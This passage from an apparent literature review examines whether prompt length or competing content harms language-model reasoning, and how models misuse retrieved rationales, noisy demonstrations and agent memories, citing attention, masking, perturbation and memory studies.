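Yinuo Liu also measured attention directly, by picking the eight heads in each model that gave the evidence the most weight in the short prompt and recording the average weight they gave it in the other versions. This average fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short prompt to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler. Across the trials with prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the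 weight had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short prompt, and then rose steeply.

These percentages favour attention partly because of the study's design. When two contradictory statements match the question equally well, the attention heads divide their weight between them and the answer becomes a guess, so both attention weight and accuracy fall. In prompts without a rival statement, attention weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, though there was little loss in accuracy to explain. Length also varied only fourfold, so it had little chance to show an effect. The gap remained from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, at 32% against 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but every competing prompt in that range contained a rival. Yinuo Liu did not test whether changing the attention would change accuracy.

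### What masking does to a prompt

Du and colleagues' masking experiment seems to be strong evidence that length does the harm, because text that the model can't attend to cannot draw attention away from anything. Yinuo Liu repeated the experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, which also lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The two sides disagree about what the loss means.

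Suppose the evidence occupies positions 1 to 100, followed by 30,000 tokens of filler and then the question. The mask gives every filler token a weight of zero, but the question still starts at position 30,101. With rotary embedding, this is the same as deleting the filler and numbering the question from 30,101. Yinuo Liu implemented the mask this way, so the model receives a short prompt whose position numbers skip 30,000 before the question.

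Du and colleagues treat that jump as the pure effect of length, but the masked prompt also contains a gap that ordinary text does not. When two tokens in a training document are 30,000 positions apart, all the tokens between them are readable. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the long distance or the unfamiliar gap does the harm.

Leaving the same filler visible tests whether distance alone causes the loss, because it keeps the positions the same and removes only the gap. On the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Distance alone should have lowered the score with visible filler too, so its effect in the masked version must depend on the gap. One possible reason is that most attention heads mainly process nearby text, and the first tokens after the gap have none. Masking lowered the score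 of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B much less.

The results on MMLU are less clear. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Yinuo Liu does not explain the drop, but long runs of blanks are presumably rare in training text, so they may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. If so, neither of Du and colleagues' cleanest controls measures the effect of length alone.

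Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.4 points on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of unrelated essays, which are readable prose with no gaps or blanks and do not imitate the evidence. Yinuo Liu overlooks this result in concluding that the masking result was the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect, and that it fails. The essays don't isolate length either, since they may distract a model more than random numbers do. But real prompts contain this kind of text, and Yinuo Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

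Distance could also affect reasoning more than retrieval. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, two of whom also worked on the 2025 length paper, write the rotary attention score between two tokens m positions apart as a sum over the pairs of dimensions that rotate together:

$$S(m)=\sum_n a_n\cos(m\,\omega_n+\phi_n)$$

Here ω_n is the speed at which pair n rotates, while a_n and φ_n depend on the content of the two tokens. In a typical Llama 3 set-up, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs therefore add something close to random noise as the distance changes, and this noise can reverse which of two tokens scores higher. For example, a query for "country" might score "France" above "chair" when both are nearby but below it when both are far away. Wu and colleagues call this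 semantic reversal.

In estimates for 49 test settings, based on the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning tasks were mostly prone to reversal. Tasks that required finding several items were mostly prone to neighbouring positions getting nearly the same score. This difference could explain why padding hurt performance on Du and colleagues' problems but not on the search for a secret code. It does not explain the masking gap, since hiding the filler leaves the distance unchanged.

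Wu and colleagues also weakened, strengthened or froze the fast pairs in selected heads, which raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama without any training. However, these are the best results from several variants tried on the same examples, and even with that selection only about 64% of the settings improved.

### Tests in which the question stays answerable

Competing text does harm even when it doesn't contradict anything. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompts at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard passages, which were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. A language model checked each hard passage and removed any that contained the answer. The other passages were a repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell steeply as the hard share rose from 0 to 10%, and only slowly after that. In one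 setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss occurred between 0 and 10%.

The softmax function explains this shape. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, hard passages scored about 2 to 3 below the right one, and the repeated filler scored about 7 to 10 below it. The average gap between hard passages and filler was 5.83, so each hard token received roughly 340 times as much weight as a filler token. When hard passages made up 10% of the text other than the right passage, they already received about 97% of the weight that went to that text.

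The same study contains some of the best evidence that length itself does harm. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and shortened the prompt in steps, removing hard passages in one series and random passages in the other. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens were left. Removing hard passages helped more only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none of them remained.

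Competition does not easily explain the second series, which kept about 26,000 hard tokens throughout and lost only random ones. If a hard token takes 340 times the weight of a random one, removing all the random text would raise the weight on the right passage by only about 1%, but accuracy rose clearly. The factor of 340 comes from the repeated filler, and random Wikipedia passages probably draw more attention than the filler did, so reduced competition may still explain part of the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter prompt. They also found that sharpening the attention during use lowered Llama's accuracy at every hard share, whereas Hu and colleagues had used sharpening to help a model find planted items in text far beyond its training length.

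A smaller experiment held the number and length of passages almost constant. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words each, with the answer in one of them. Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly when it received only the right snippet, and 24.5% when the other 19 were the closest matches from a keyword search. Replacing 15 of those 19 with distant matches raised this to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5% in the same three conditions, and the final increase could be due to chance.

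Most of the loss remained after most of the competitors were removed. Length could explain this, but four close matches were still in the prompt, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest a few are enough to do much of the damage. With 80-word snippets, Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact answers did not recover at all.

Unrelated text seems to harm newer and larger models much less. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts through old books, with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Cutting the surrounding prose to shrink each prompt to a quarter of its length, while keeping every fact, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 0.196 to 0.279 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.325 to 0.429. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed, at 0.725 against 0.733 and 0.933 against 0.950. Arjmandi describes both as already at their ceiling, but Opus 4.7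 was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so its errors had causes other than the extra prose. A quarter of the samples contained no prose, which makes the average effect look smaller.

Arjmandi also tested longer prompts that list the links of a network and ask which points can be reached from a given start. The irrelevant links look exactly like the relevant ones, and removing them made no significant difference to any of the four models. The result was different on a third task, in which the model has to reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation. Removing the irrelevant turns lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.112, which would not be expected from either length or competition.

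### What each view predicts for a prompt of rationales

A prompt might contain one useful rationale and nine others. The nine could be distilled rationales of about 100 tokens each or full thinking traces of 5,000, and they could come from similar or unrelated problems. The length and competing-content explanations predict different results across these cases.

| Added to the useful rationale | If length does the harm | If competing content does the harm |
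|---|---|---|
| Nine distilled rationales for similar problems, 900 tokens | Little loss | Clear loss |
| Nine traces for similar problems, 45,000 tokens | Clear loss | Clear loss |
| Nine traces for unrelated problems, 45,000 tokens | The same clear loss | Little loss |
| Ordinary unrelated prose, 45,000 tokens | The same clear loss | Little or no loss |

The experiments described earlier with real rationales fit the competing-content explanation somewhat better. In Chung and colleagues' tests, solutions to similar geometry problems gave worse results than the same number of solutions to dissimilar ones. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on geometry with 16 demonstrations as with 128. If length itself did harm, the score would have fallen unless the extra demonstrations helped by just as much. ReasoningBank's decline, if real, happened within about a thousand tokens.

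But rationales do not compete the way Yinuo Liu's statements do. A rationale for another problem gives that problem's answer, so it does not contradict the useful rationale. In that respect, it is more like a statement about a different noun, which did little harm. A rationale is dangerous when its method seems to answer the new question but does not, like the tap rationale in the invented example.

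Applying a method to a new problem is also more like solving GSM8K problems than looking up a code, and the evidence that length harms performance is strongest for reasoning tasks. Adding 45,000 tokens of unrelated traces could therefore do real harm to a small open model's performance. The last row of the table is the one to test first, with fluent prose as the padding, because whitespace and masking each introduce their own problems.

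## How models copy or misapply a rationale they have found

Removing padding and competing text from a prompt helps a model find the useful rationale, but the model can still misuse it. A model can use a retrieved fact by repeating it, but to use a method it has to judge whether the method fits the new problem and then apply it to different numbers, and it can get either step wrong.

### Traces from a stronger model

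Wang and colleagues tested whether worked examples can help reasoning models. DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without them, and OpenAI advises against step-by-step prompts for its own. One possible reason was that the standard examples dated from weaker models and held newer ones back. The team therefore retrieved traces by DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than any model they tested.

The experiments used three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and two R1-distilled models, with 7 and 32 billion, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The models were tested on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school math competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

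Adding one trace lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one trace and by 4 to 8% with three. If these figures are percentage points, like the other differences in the paper, a 6-point loss on AIME is only about two problems. But accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and test, and the loss grew with the number of traces.

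The harm to the R1-distilled models is the most surprising case. The traces had the same style as these models' training data, so unfamiliar writing can't explain it. Some theorists also argue that learning from examples in a prompt works much like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training. If so, R1 traces in the prompt should have acted like a little more of the training these models had already received.

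Limited context space may explain part of the loss. Wang and colleagues capped the context at 32,000 tokens. On AIME, a trace with its answer averaged about 6,900 tokens, so three took up about 20,700 and left about 11,000 for the new problem and the model's own reasoning. On GPQA, where the losses were smaller, three examples took up fewer than 10,000. This explanation is an inference from the paper's settings, and it fits the losses with three traces better than those with one, which left about 25,000 tokens free.

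### Copying a solution and missing its method

Wang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's work into two stages. The model writes a trace z for the new question x, and then an answer y. With demonstrations D in the prompt, the probability of a particular trace and answer is

$$p(y,z\mid x,D)=p(z\mid x,D)\;p(y\mid x,z,D)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing that trace, and the second is the probability of giving that answer after it. Both depend on the demonstrations D, so demonstrations can lead the model into bad reasoning or pull its answer away from sound reasoning.

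Wang and colleagues identified two faults from failed attempts. In "semantic misleading", the new problem is worded so much like a demonstration that the model treats them as the same problem and copies the demonstration's steps or even its conclusion. In "strategy transfer failure", the demonstration contains a useful method, but the model fails to extract or adapt it.

Their main example of copying involves the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration arranges them into two four-digit numbers that differ as little as possible, and its trace splits them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem depends on how many eight-digit numbers use each of these digits once and are divisible by 22. Such a number must end in an even digit and be divisible by 11, so the sums of the digits in odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11 (possibly 0). The model reused the split from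 the demonstration and concluded that both sums are 18.

The number it copied is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and they can't differ by more than 16. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums are 18. The model lacked this argument and the condition on the last digit. Eight sets of four digits add up to 18, and each allows 4! × 4! = 576 arrangements, which gives 4,608 numbers. Only half of them end in an even digit, so a model that omitted this condition would get twice the right count.

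The example of failed transfer is about seating. The demonstration turns a general rule into a list of forbidden pairs of neighbours (A–B, B–C and so on). In the new problem, people must sit in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The same method would list the forbidden triples of chairs, starting with 1–2–3 and 2–3–4. Instead, the model assumed that no two people may sit side by side. With eight people, the correct rule allows 2,907 sets of chairs, but the model's rule allows only 9.

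This case could equally count as copying, since the model applied the demonstration's ban on pairs. A physics example separates the two faults better. The demonstration computes how far an unstable particle travels by taking its lifetime at rest, lengthening that lifetime because the particle moves near the speed of light, and multiplying by the speed. On a similar problem, the model left out the lengthening, which a faithful copy would have included, and got too short a distance.

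Wang and colleagues chose these cases by hand. They don't report how often each fault occurred, or whether the same model made the same mistakes without a demonstration.

### Similar wording, different method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed in *MATH-Perturb* that models make such mistakes without a demonstration. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, changing as few words as possible. The original method still solves the first version of each problem but not the second, which is harder. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the first versions and 78% of the harder ones.

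Some of that drop only reflects harder problems, so the errors are more informative. In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be the middle one of the three, which divides the probability by three, to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its errors came from following the original reasoning.

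The original problem was not in the prompt, so the model must have learned the method in training. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude on the harder versions, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to reusing a learned method in this way. Some of the copying that Wang and colleagues attribute to demonstrations might therefore have happened without them.

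When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, models could do worse on the harder version, because they missed the small difference between the two problems and followed the example. Top-k retrieval would select that same example. Huang and colleagues used an encoder to search the 279 originals for the source of each harder version, and measured the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a source in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The result was 0.986, so the source came first at least 97% of the time. In this collection, a high similarity score was almost no help in detecting that the method no longer applied.

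### Remedies as tests of the diagnosis

If demonstrations do harm at the answer stage, removing them before that stage should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with one demonstration and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. Each model wrote its trace with the demonstration in the prompt, then wrote its answer from a new prompt that contained only the question and that trace. Accuracy was higher than with the demonstration left in but lower than with no demonstration, which suggests that some of the harm occurred at the answer stage and the rest was already in the trace.

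Their fuller remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the old solution out of the prompt while the model solves the new problem. The model first lists what the two questions share and where they differ, without solving the new one. It then uses this comparison and the demonstration's trace to extract the techniques likely to carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem from those notes. The published prompt for this last step still includes the old question, so similar wording could mislead the model. A longer version, Insight-to-Solve+, also has the model check and revise its own reasoning up to three times.

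The table compares these methods with three that use no demonstration. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. In voting, it answers 3 or 32 times, and the most common answer is chosen. All scores are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Self-refinement | 3 votes | Insight-to-Solve | 32 votes | Insight-to-Solve+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
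| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 56.7 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

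Insight-to-Solve beat the direct answer in every row, by 4 to 6 points on AIME and by at most about 2 on GPQA. The largest gain was for GPT-4.1, which rose from 34% to 48% on AIME. One demonstration therefore stopped being harmful, which supports the claim that the old solution is harmful when it stays in the prompt.

The table gives much weaker evidence that the demonstration helped. Voting over three answers scored within one AIME problem of Insight-to-Solve for every model, and within 0.2 points of it on GPQA. Voting over 32 answers, which takes about as many passes over the question as Insight-to-Solve+, did slightly better than that method on AIME and slightly worse in two of the three GPQA rows. Measuring the demonstration's contribution would require running the same procedure without it, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

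### Why Qwen3-8B loses in one study and gains in another

Qwen3-8B was one of the models that lost accuracy with one to three traces, but it gained about 9 points on geometry between 16 and 128 demonstrations in the many-shot experiments by Chung and colleagues. The two studies differ in most respects.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | Unedited traces by DeepSeek-R1 | Solutions supplied with the dataset |
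| Average length | About 6,100 tokens on AIME, 3,000 on GPQA | At most about 1,000 tokens |
| Choice | Most similar questions, chosen anew each time | One fixed set of problems of the same type |
| Number | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Compared with | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
| Token limit | 32,000 | Up to 131,000 |
| Test | AIME and GPQA | Geometry, number theory, detective novels |

The results may not conflict, because they start from different numbers of demonstrations. Chung and colleagues list scores only from 16 demonstrations up, so we can't tell from them whether the first few helped or hurt. A model could lose accuracy with its first three demonstrations and recover some of it by the hundredth.

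If the conflict is real, similarity retrieval is the best-supported explanation. Chung and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks even with ordinary dataset solutions, so it can hurt accuracy without long traces.

The form of the rationales probably matters too, since a model given an unedited trace has to work out which steps to keep. Unfamiliar writing may also reduce accuracy, as Qwen3-8B did worse with a stronger model's rationales. But unfamiliarity is probably not the main explanation, because the R1-distilled models lost accuracy with traces in a familiar style.

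This ranking of causes is an inference, since neither study varied them one at a time. A direct test would give Qwen3-8B the same questions and token limit in every run. It would compare all four combinations of demonstration format (raw traces or short solutions) and problem selection (similar or fixed), along with a run with no demonstrations.

### Mistaken and irrelevant steps

Retrieved rationales can contain errors. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples per question and inserted extra steps into the examples' reasoning, but left their questions and final answers correct.

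One task was addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that reaches 9 carries over. In 86 + 57, the right column gives 6 + 7 = 13, which is one 9 with 4 left over, so the last digit is 4 and 1 is carried. The left column gives 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which is one 9 with 5 left over, so the answer is 154. An irrelevant step in such a rationale might list the Earth's five oceans. A misleading step might add "13 + 8 = 21", which is correct in base 10 but is not part of the method.

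GPT-3.5 answered 46.4% of the base-9 questions correctly when each rationale in its examples contained only its eight proper steps. Adding two, four and six irrelevant steps to each rationale lowered accuracy to 39.3%, 30.3% and 26.6%. Adding the same numbers of misleading steps lowered it to 23.2%, 10.1% and 6.0%. Accuracy fell less on questions about family relations, from 45.7% to 41.4% with the largest number of irrelevant steps and to 28.3% with the largest number of misleading ones.

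Voting over several answers raised the base-9 score to 61.5% with clean examples, but the score was only 7.5% with six misleading steps, probably because most of the answers had been misled in the same way. Having the model correct its own response often made the results worse. Giving it one clean rationale did help, since it could compare that rationale with the noisy ones and rewrite them.

Later results suggest that a flawed rationale isn't always harmful. Chung and colleagues used two models that don't write a thinking trace to solve training problems, and kept only the solutions with wrong final answers. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with 16 of its own wrong solutions in the prompt and 23.6% with 16 correct ones from the dataset. Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.1% with the wrong solutions and 58.4% with the correct ones. With 90 demonstrations, both models still scored higher with the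 wrong solutions, Llama by 3.3 points and Qwen by 2.1.

The two findings are compatible if the models needed the examples to different degrees. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on them for the rules of an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, so stray steps corrupted the procedure it was learning. Models have already learned much of school geometry, and a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound steps. This explanation is an inference, and the findings also come from different models.

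### Lessons from failed attempts

Errors in an agent's memory can spread, because the agent may repeat them in its next record. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured this with AgentDriver, a driving agent. The researchers retrieved the same examples for each task as before, but replaced the agent's own stored attempts with correct ones. A memory that kept every task then performed about as well as a more selective one, so the quality of the stored attempts seems to have mattered more than their number.

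ReasoningBank frames its lessons as advice or warnings, depending on whether a language model labels the attempt a success or failure. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared those labels with WebArena's scoring on the same 187 shopping tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used.

The judge labelled 96 of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts as successes, but 52.9% of those had failed. It labelled 67 of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts as successes, and 59.5% of those had failed. Of the attempts it labelled as failures, 40.7% of Gemini's and 18.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's had succeeded. These figures imply that the judge was right about 53% of Gemini's attempts and 67% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Labelling every attempt a failure would have been right 56% and 74% of the time, respectively.

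A stronger judge might not do much better. The judge reads the agent's written reasoning and final reply, and sometimes the last web page, but not the pages in between. That often isn't enough to determine whether the agent found a price or made it up. Hajimiri and colleagues estimate that a full record of a ten-step task could take hundreds of thousands of tokens, more than the task itself.

The agents still mentioned these lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average. Gemini mentioned at least one lesson in more than 95% of its tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in more than 75%. But ReasoningBank instructs the agent to discuss each lesson before acting, so a mention doesn't prove that the lesson changed anything.

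An agent had to name the five best-selling products of 2023, and its search returned a lesson about handling ties in rankings. The agent concentrated on breaking ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong, apparently because of the lesson. An agent without memory read the same sales report and named all five correctly. The lesson may well have been sound advice for the task that produced it.

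Hajimiri and colleagues did not measure how much the false labels lowered success. With Gemini 3 Flash, ReasoningBank completed 45.5% of the shopping tasks, compared with 45.8% for a plain agent with the same ten-step limit. Ouyang and colleagues had reported a gain of more than ten points on these tasks with an older Gemini model. Bad lessons could have cancelled the benefit, but newer models may also need less advice, and the two agents used different prompts and settings.

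Deleting a bad lesson may not undo its effects. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the agent stores that attempt, and a later summary of the attempt repeats the fault under a new heading. They compared stores of raw records, written lessons or both, using three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments.

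Raw records beat written lessons in seven of the nine combinations. The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, did worse with both kinds of memory than with either alone on all three sets of tasks. It completed 7.2% of the science experiments with both, 20.0% with records alone, 18.9% with lessons alone and 9.4% with no memory. Gemma 4, a stronger model, did better with both than with either alone on two of the sets, so a capable model may be able to sort through both kinds.

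The researchers then built a system that stores only raw records, writes fresh guidance for each task and deletes it afterwards. It averaged about 60% across the nine combinations, compared with 54% for records alone and 49% for stored lessons. This fits their account, but tailoring the guidance to each task could explain the gain by itself. Their direct evidence that errors reappear in new lessons is an association between older lessons and later ones.

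### Correct memories that the model misapplies

A model can misapply a memory even when the search returns the right one. One record in *MemFail* describes a character, Eldra, who weaves pressed leaves into bookmarks during autumn. The model was asked whether Eldra would do this in March. The search returned the right memory, including the season, but the model answered "maybe" and speculated about leftover bookmarks. The benchmark's answer is no, because March is not autumn. "During autumn" does not strictly rule out an exception in March, but leftover bookmarks have nothing to do with weaving new ones.

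Such failures were rare in MemFail, and in most of its tests they did not become more common when the number of retrieved memories rose from 5 to 20. The exception was a test that asked about a person missing from the memory store. With more memories in the prompt, the model sometimes replied that it had no memory of that person and then answered based on someone else's habits. MemFail's questions usually require only one check, such as whether March falls in autumn. Applying a retrieved method to a new problem can require many checks, so these errors are probably more common with rationales.

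## What a long prompt does to the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model adds its own text to the context before it answers, and that text is often longer than the retrieved rationales. The prompt can change how the model reasons, and the added text can then make the prompt harder to use.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the model writes. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of n tokens would receive n/(n + t) of it after the model had written t tokens, which falls roughly as 1/t once t is large. A 3,000-token prompt would receive about 9% after 29,000 tokens of reasoning, a normal length for a hard math problem. This is only a baseline, because real heads don't spread their attention evenly and retrieval heads may still find the rationale.

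### Shorter reasoning after unrelated text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured how the prompt changes a model's reasoning by giving five reasoning models the same problems in four settings: alone, together with a second problem to solve, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a conversation. The problems were 400 olympiad questions with short answers and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

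In each cell of the table, the first number is for the problem alone and the second is for the problem after the Shakespeare plays.

| Model | Olympiad accuracy (%) | Olympiad reasoning tokens | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 / 67.8 | 28,771 / 16,415 | 85.1 / 82.1 | 12,364 / 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 / 67.0 | 9,240 / 6,252 | 84.1 / 82.6 | 3,638 / 2,047 |
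| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 / 64.0 | 24,180 / 11,876 | 78.3 / 57.6 | 10,762 / 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 / 80.3 | 23,090 / 19,879 | 89.6 / 89.6 | 12,927 / 10,922 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 / 70.8 | 29,615 / 23,380 | 81.6 / 78.0 | 11,121 / 7,619 |

Every model wrote shorter reasoning after the plays, and all five lost accuracy on the olympiad problems. Gemini solved ten fewer, which could be chance, but gpt-oss-120b solved 39 fewer. Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy. The largest cut, 74%, occurred when Gemini answered GPQA questions as the second turn of a conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than a point.

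On 500 problems from the MATH collection, inserting a few hundred unrelated tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions cut it by half. A prompt with a few distilled rationales is already a few hundred tokens long.

Shakespeare's text is very different from rationales, so Rodionov and colleagues also filled the prompt with olympiad lemmas and their proofs. The results barely changed. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with 15,465 reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% with 11,055. The researchers had not chosen the lemmas to help with the particular problem, so this test resembles a prompt full of retrieved rationales that are not useful.

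### Fewer checks before the answer

Most of the reasoning that was cut came after the model first stated a candidate answer. On the MATH problems, Qwen3-32B reached that point after 797 tokens when the problem came alone and after 698 when the problem followed the plays, 12% fewer. The rest of the trace, much of it checking, shrank by 36%.

A trace might contain fewer checks because its own steps left less to doubt. To separate this effect from the prompt's, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B rewrite them, changing only the text before the problem. With no extra text, the model ended its reasoning within the 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays there, it did so in 46%, and words such as "wait" and "but" became less than half as common. The same partial traces also received the highest confidence rating far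 more often when the plays were in the prompt.

This is good evidence that the prompt itself suppresses checking in Qwen3-32B. The effect is less general than the paper suggests, because Gemma 4 ended its traces equally often with and without Shakespeare in this test and changed only after earlier conversation turns.

It is less clear whether the missing checks explain the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces written after the plays. Gemma's olympiad score rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, rising from 67.8% to 69.3% with the plays removed, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone.

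Another experiment used Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, retrained on examples with irrelevant text in front. When 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the MATH problems, the retrained model's reasoning stayed almost the same length, but its score still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the retraining. Restoring the length of the reasoning therefore restored little of the accuracy. Telling models to use maximum effort had mixed results. With that instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more but scored about two points lower.

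Some added text makes reasoning longer instead. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave DeepSeek-R1 100 factual questions, each with a passage. Its responses averaged 199 tokens when the passage was correct and 1,311 when it was irrelevant, because the model kept searching for an answer that was not there. Its reasoning traces also grew when examples in the prompt were mislabelled, from an average of 407 tokens with every label right to 2,412 with 75% wrong.

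The difference may lie in how easily a model can dismiss the text. Qwen3-32B mentioned Shakespeare only briefly in its traces, if at all, and moved on. Retrieved rationales are chosen because they seem relevant, so several that conflict could lengthen the reasoning, while several that only take up space could shorten it. If so, trace length alone is a poor guide to whether a prompt is doing harm.

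### Looking something up after reasoning

Even when a model reasons well, it may have trouble going back to the prompt for a detail. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) call this "lost in thought" in *RecaLLM*. They gave open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, containing a table of keys that were each paired with a random ten-character string. One version of the prompt stated which key to look up, while in the other the model had to solve a math problem to find the key.

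In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average accuracy for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the second is the average for prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment.

| Model | Key stated | Math problem first | Math first, key then supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 / 25.5 | 27.1 / 2.2 | 40.7 / 7.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 61.1 / 15.8 | 32.0 / 2.0 | 32.8 / 5.7 |
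| ProLong 8B | 79.5 / 30.3 | 7.7 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 33.8 | 33.0 / 11.9 | 37.7 / 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 82.2 / 43.2 | 47.6 / 8.8 | 53.2 / 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9 / 37.0 | 53.4 / 14.9 | 52.5 / 17.9 |

All the models did much worse when the math problem came first, although they still solved the math with high accuracy. The extra reasoning was short, about 400 tokens for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The R1-distilled model wrote less in the math version than in the direct one and still did worse, so the amount of text between the table and the answer can't be the whole cause.

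For the follow-up, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had solved the math problem correctly. They stopped it where it first tried to look up the value, then inserted the right key and the exact start of the matching line. The model only had to copy the rest of the line. In one example, Qwen3-8B had correctly worked out the key 2880 but given a wrong string. With "2880," supplied, it repeated the wrong string.

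They conclude that the models fail mainly at copying, because supplying the key helped only modestly. But copying here includes locating the line among at least 200 others, so the attention heads that search the prompt could also be at fault. Some models also often didn't attempt the lookup. With the longer prompts, Llama 3.1 8B attempted it in only 61% of the cases where it had solved the math.

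Their remedy lets a model quote from its context while it reasons. The model writes a marker that opens a recall passage, and the program then allows only tokens that continue an exact match in the prompt or the earlier reasoning. If the model has written "2880" and that string occurs only once in the context, only one continuation is possible. This prevents the model from inventing a quotation, though it can still quote the wrong line. In the recitation that Du and colleagues used, the model copies the evidence before it starts reasoning, whereas a recall passage can come later, once the model has worked out what it needs.

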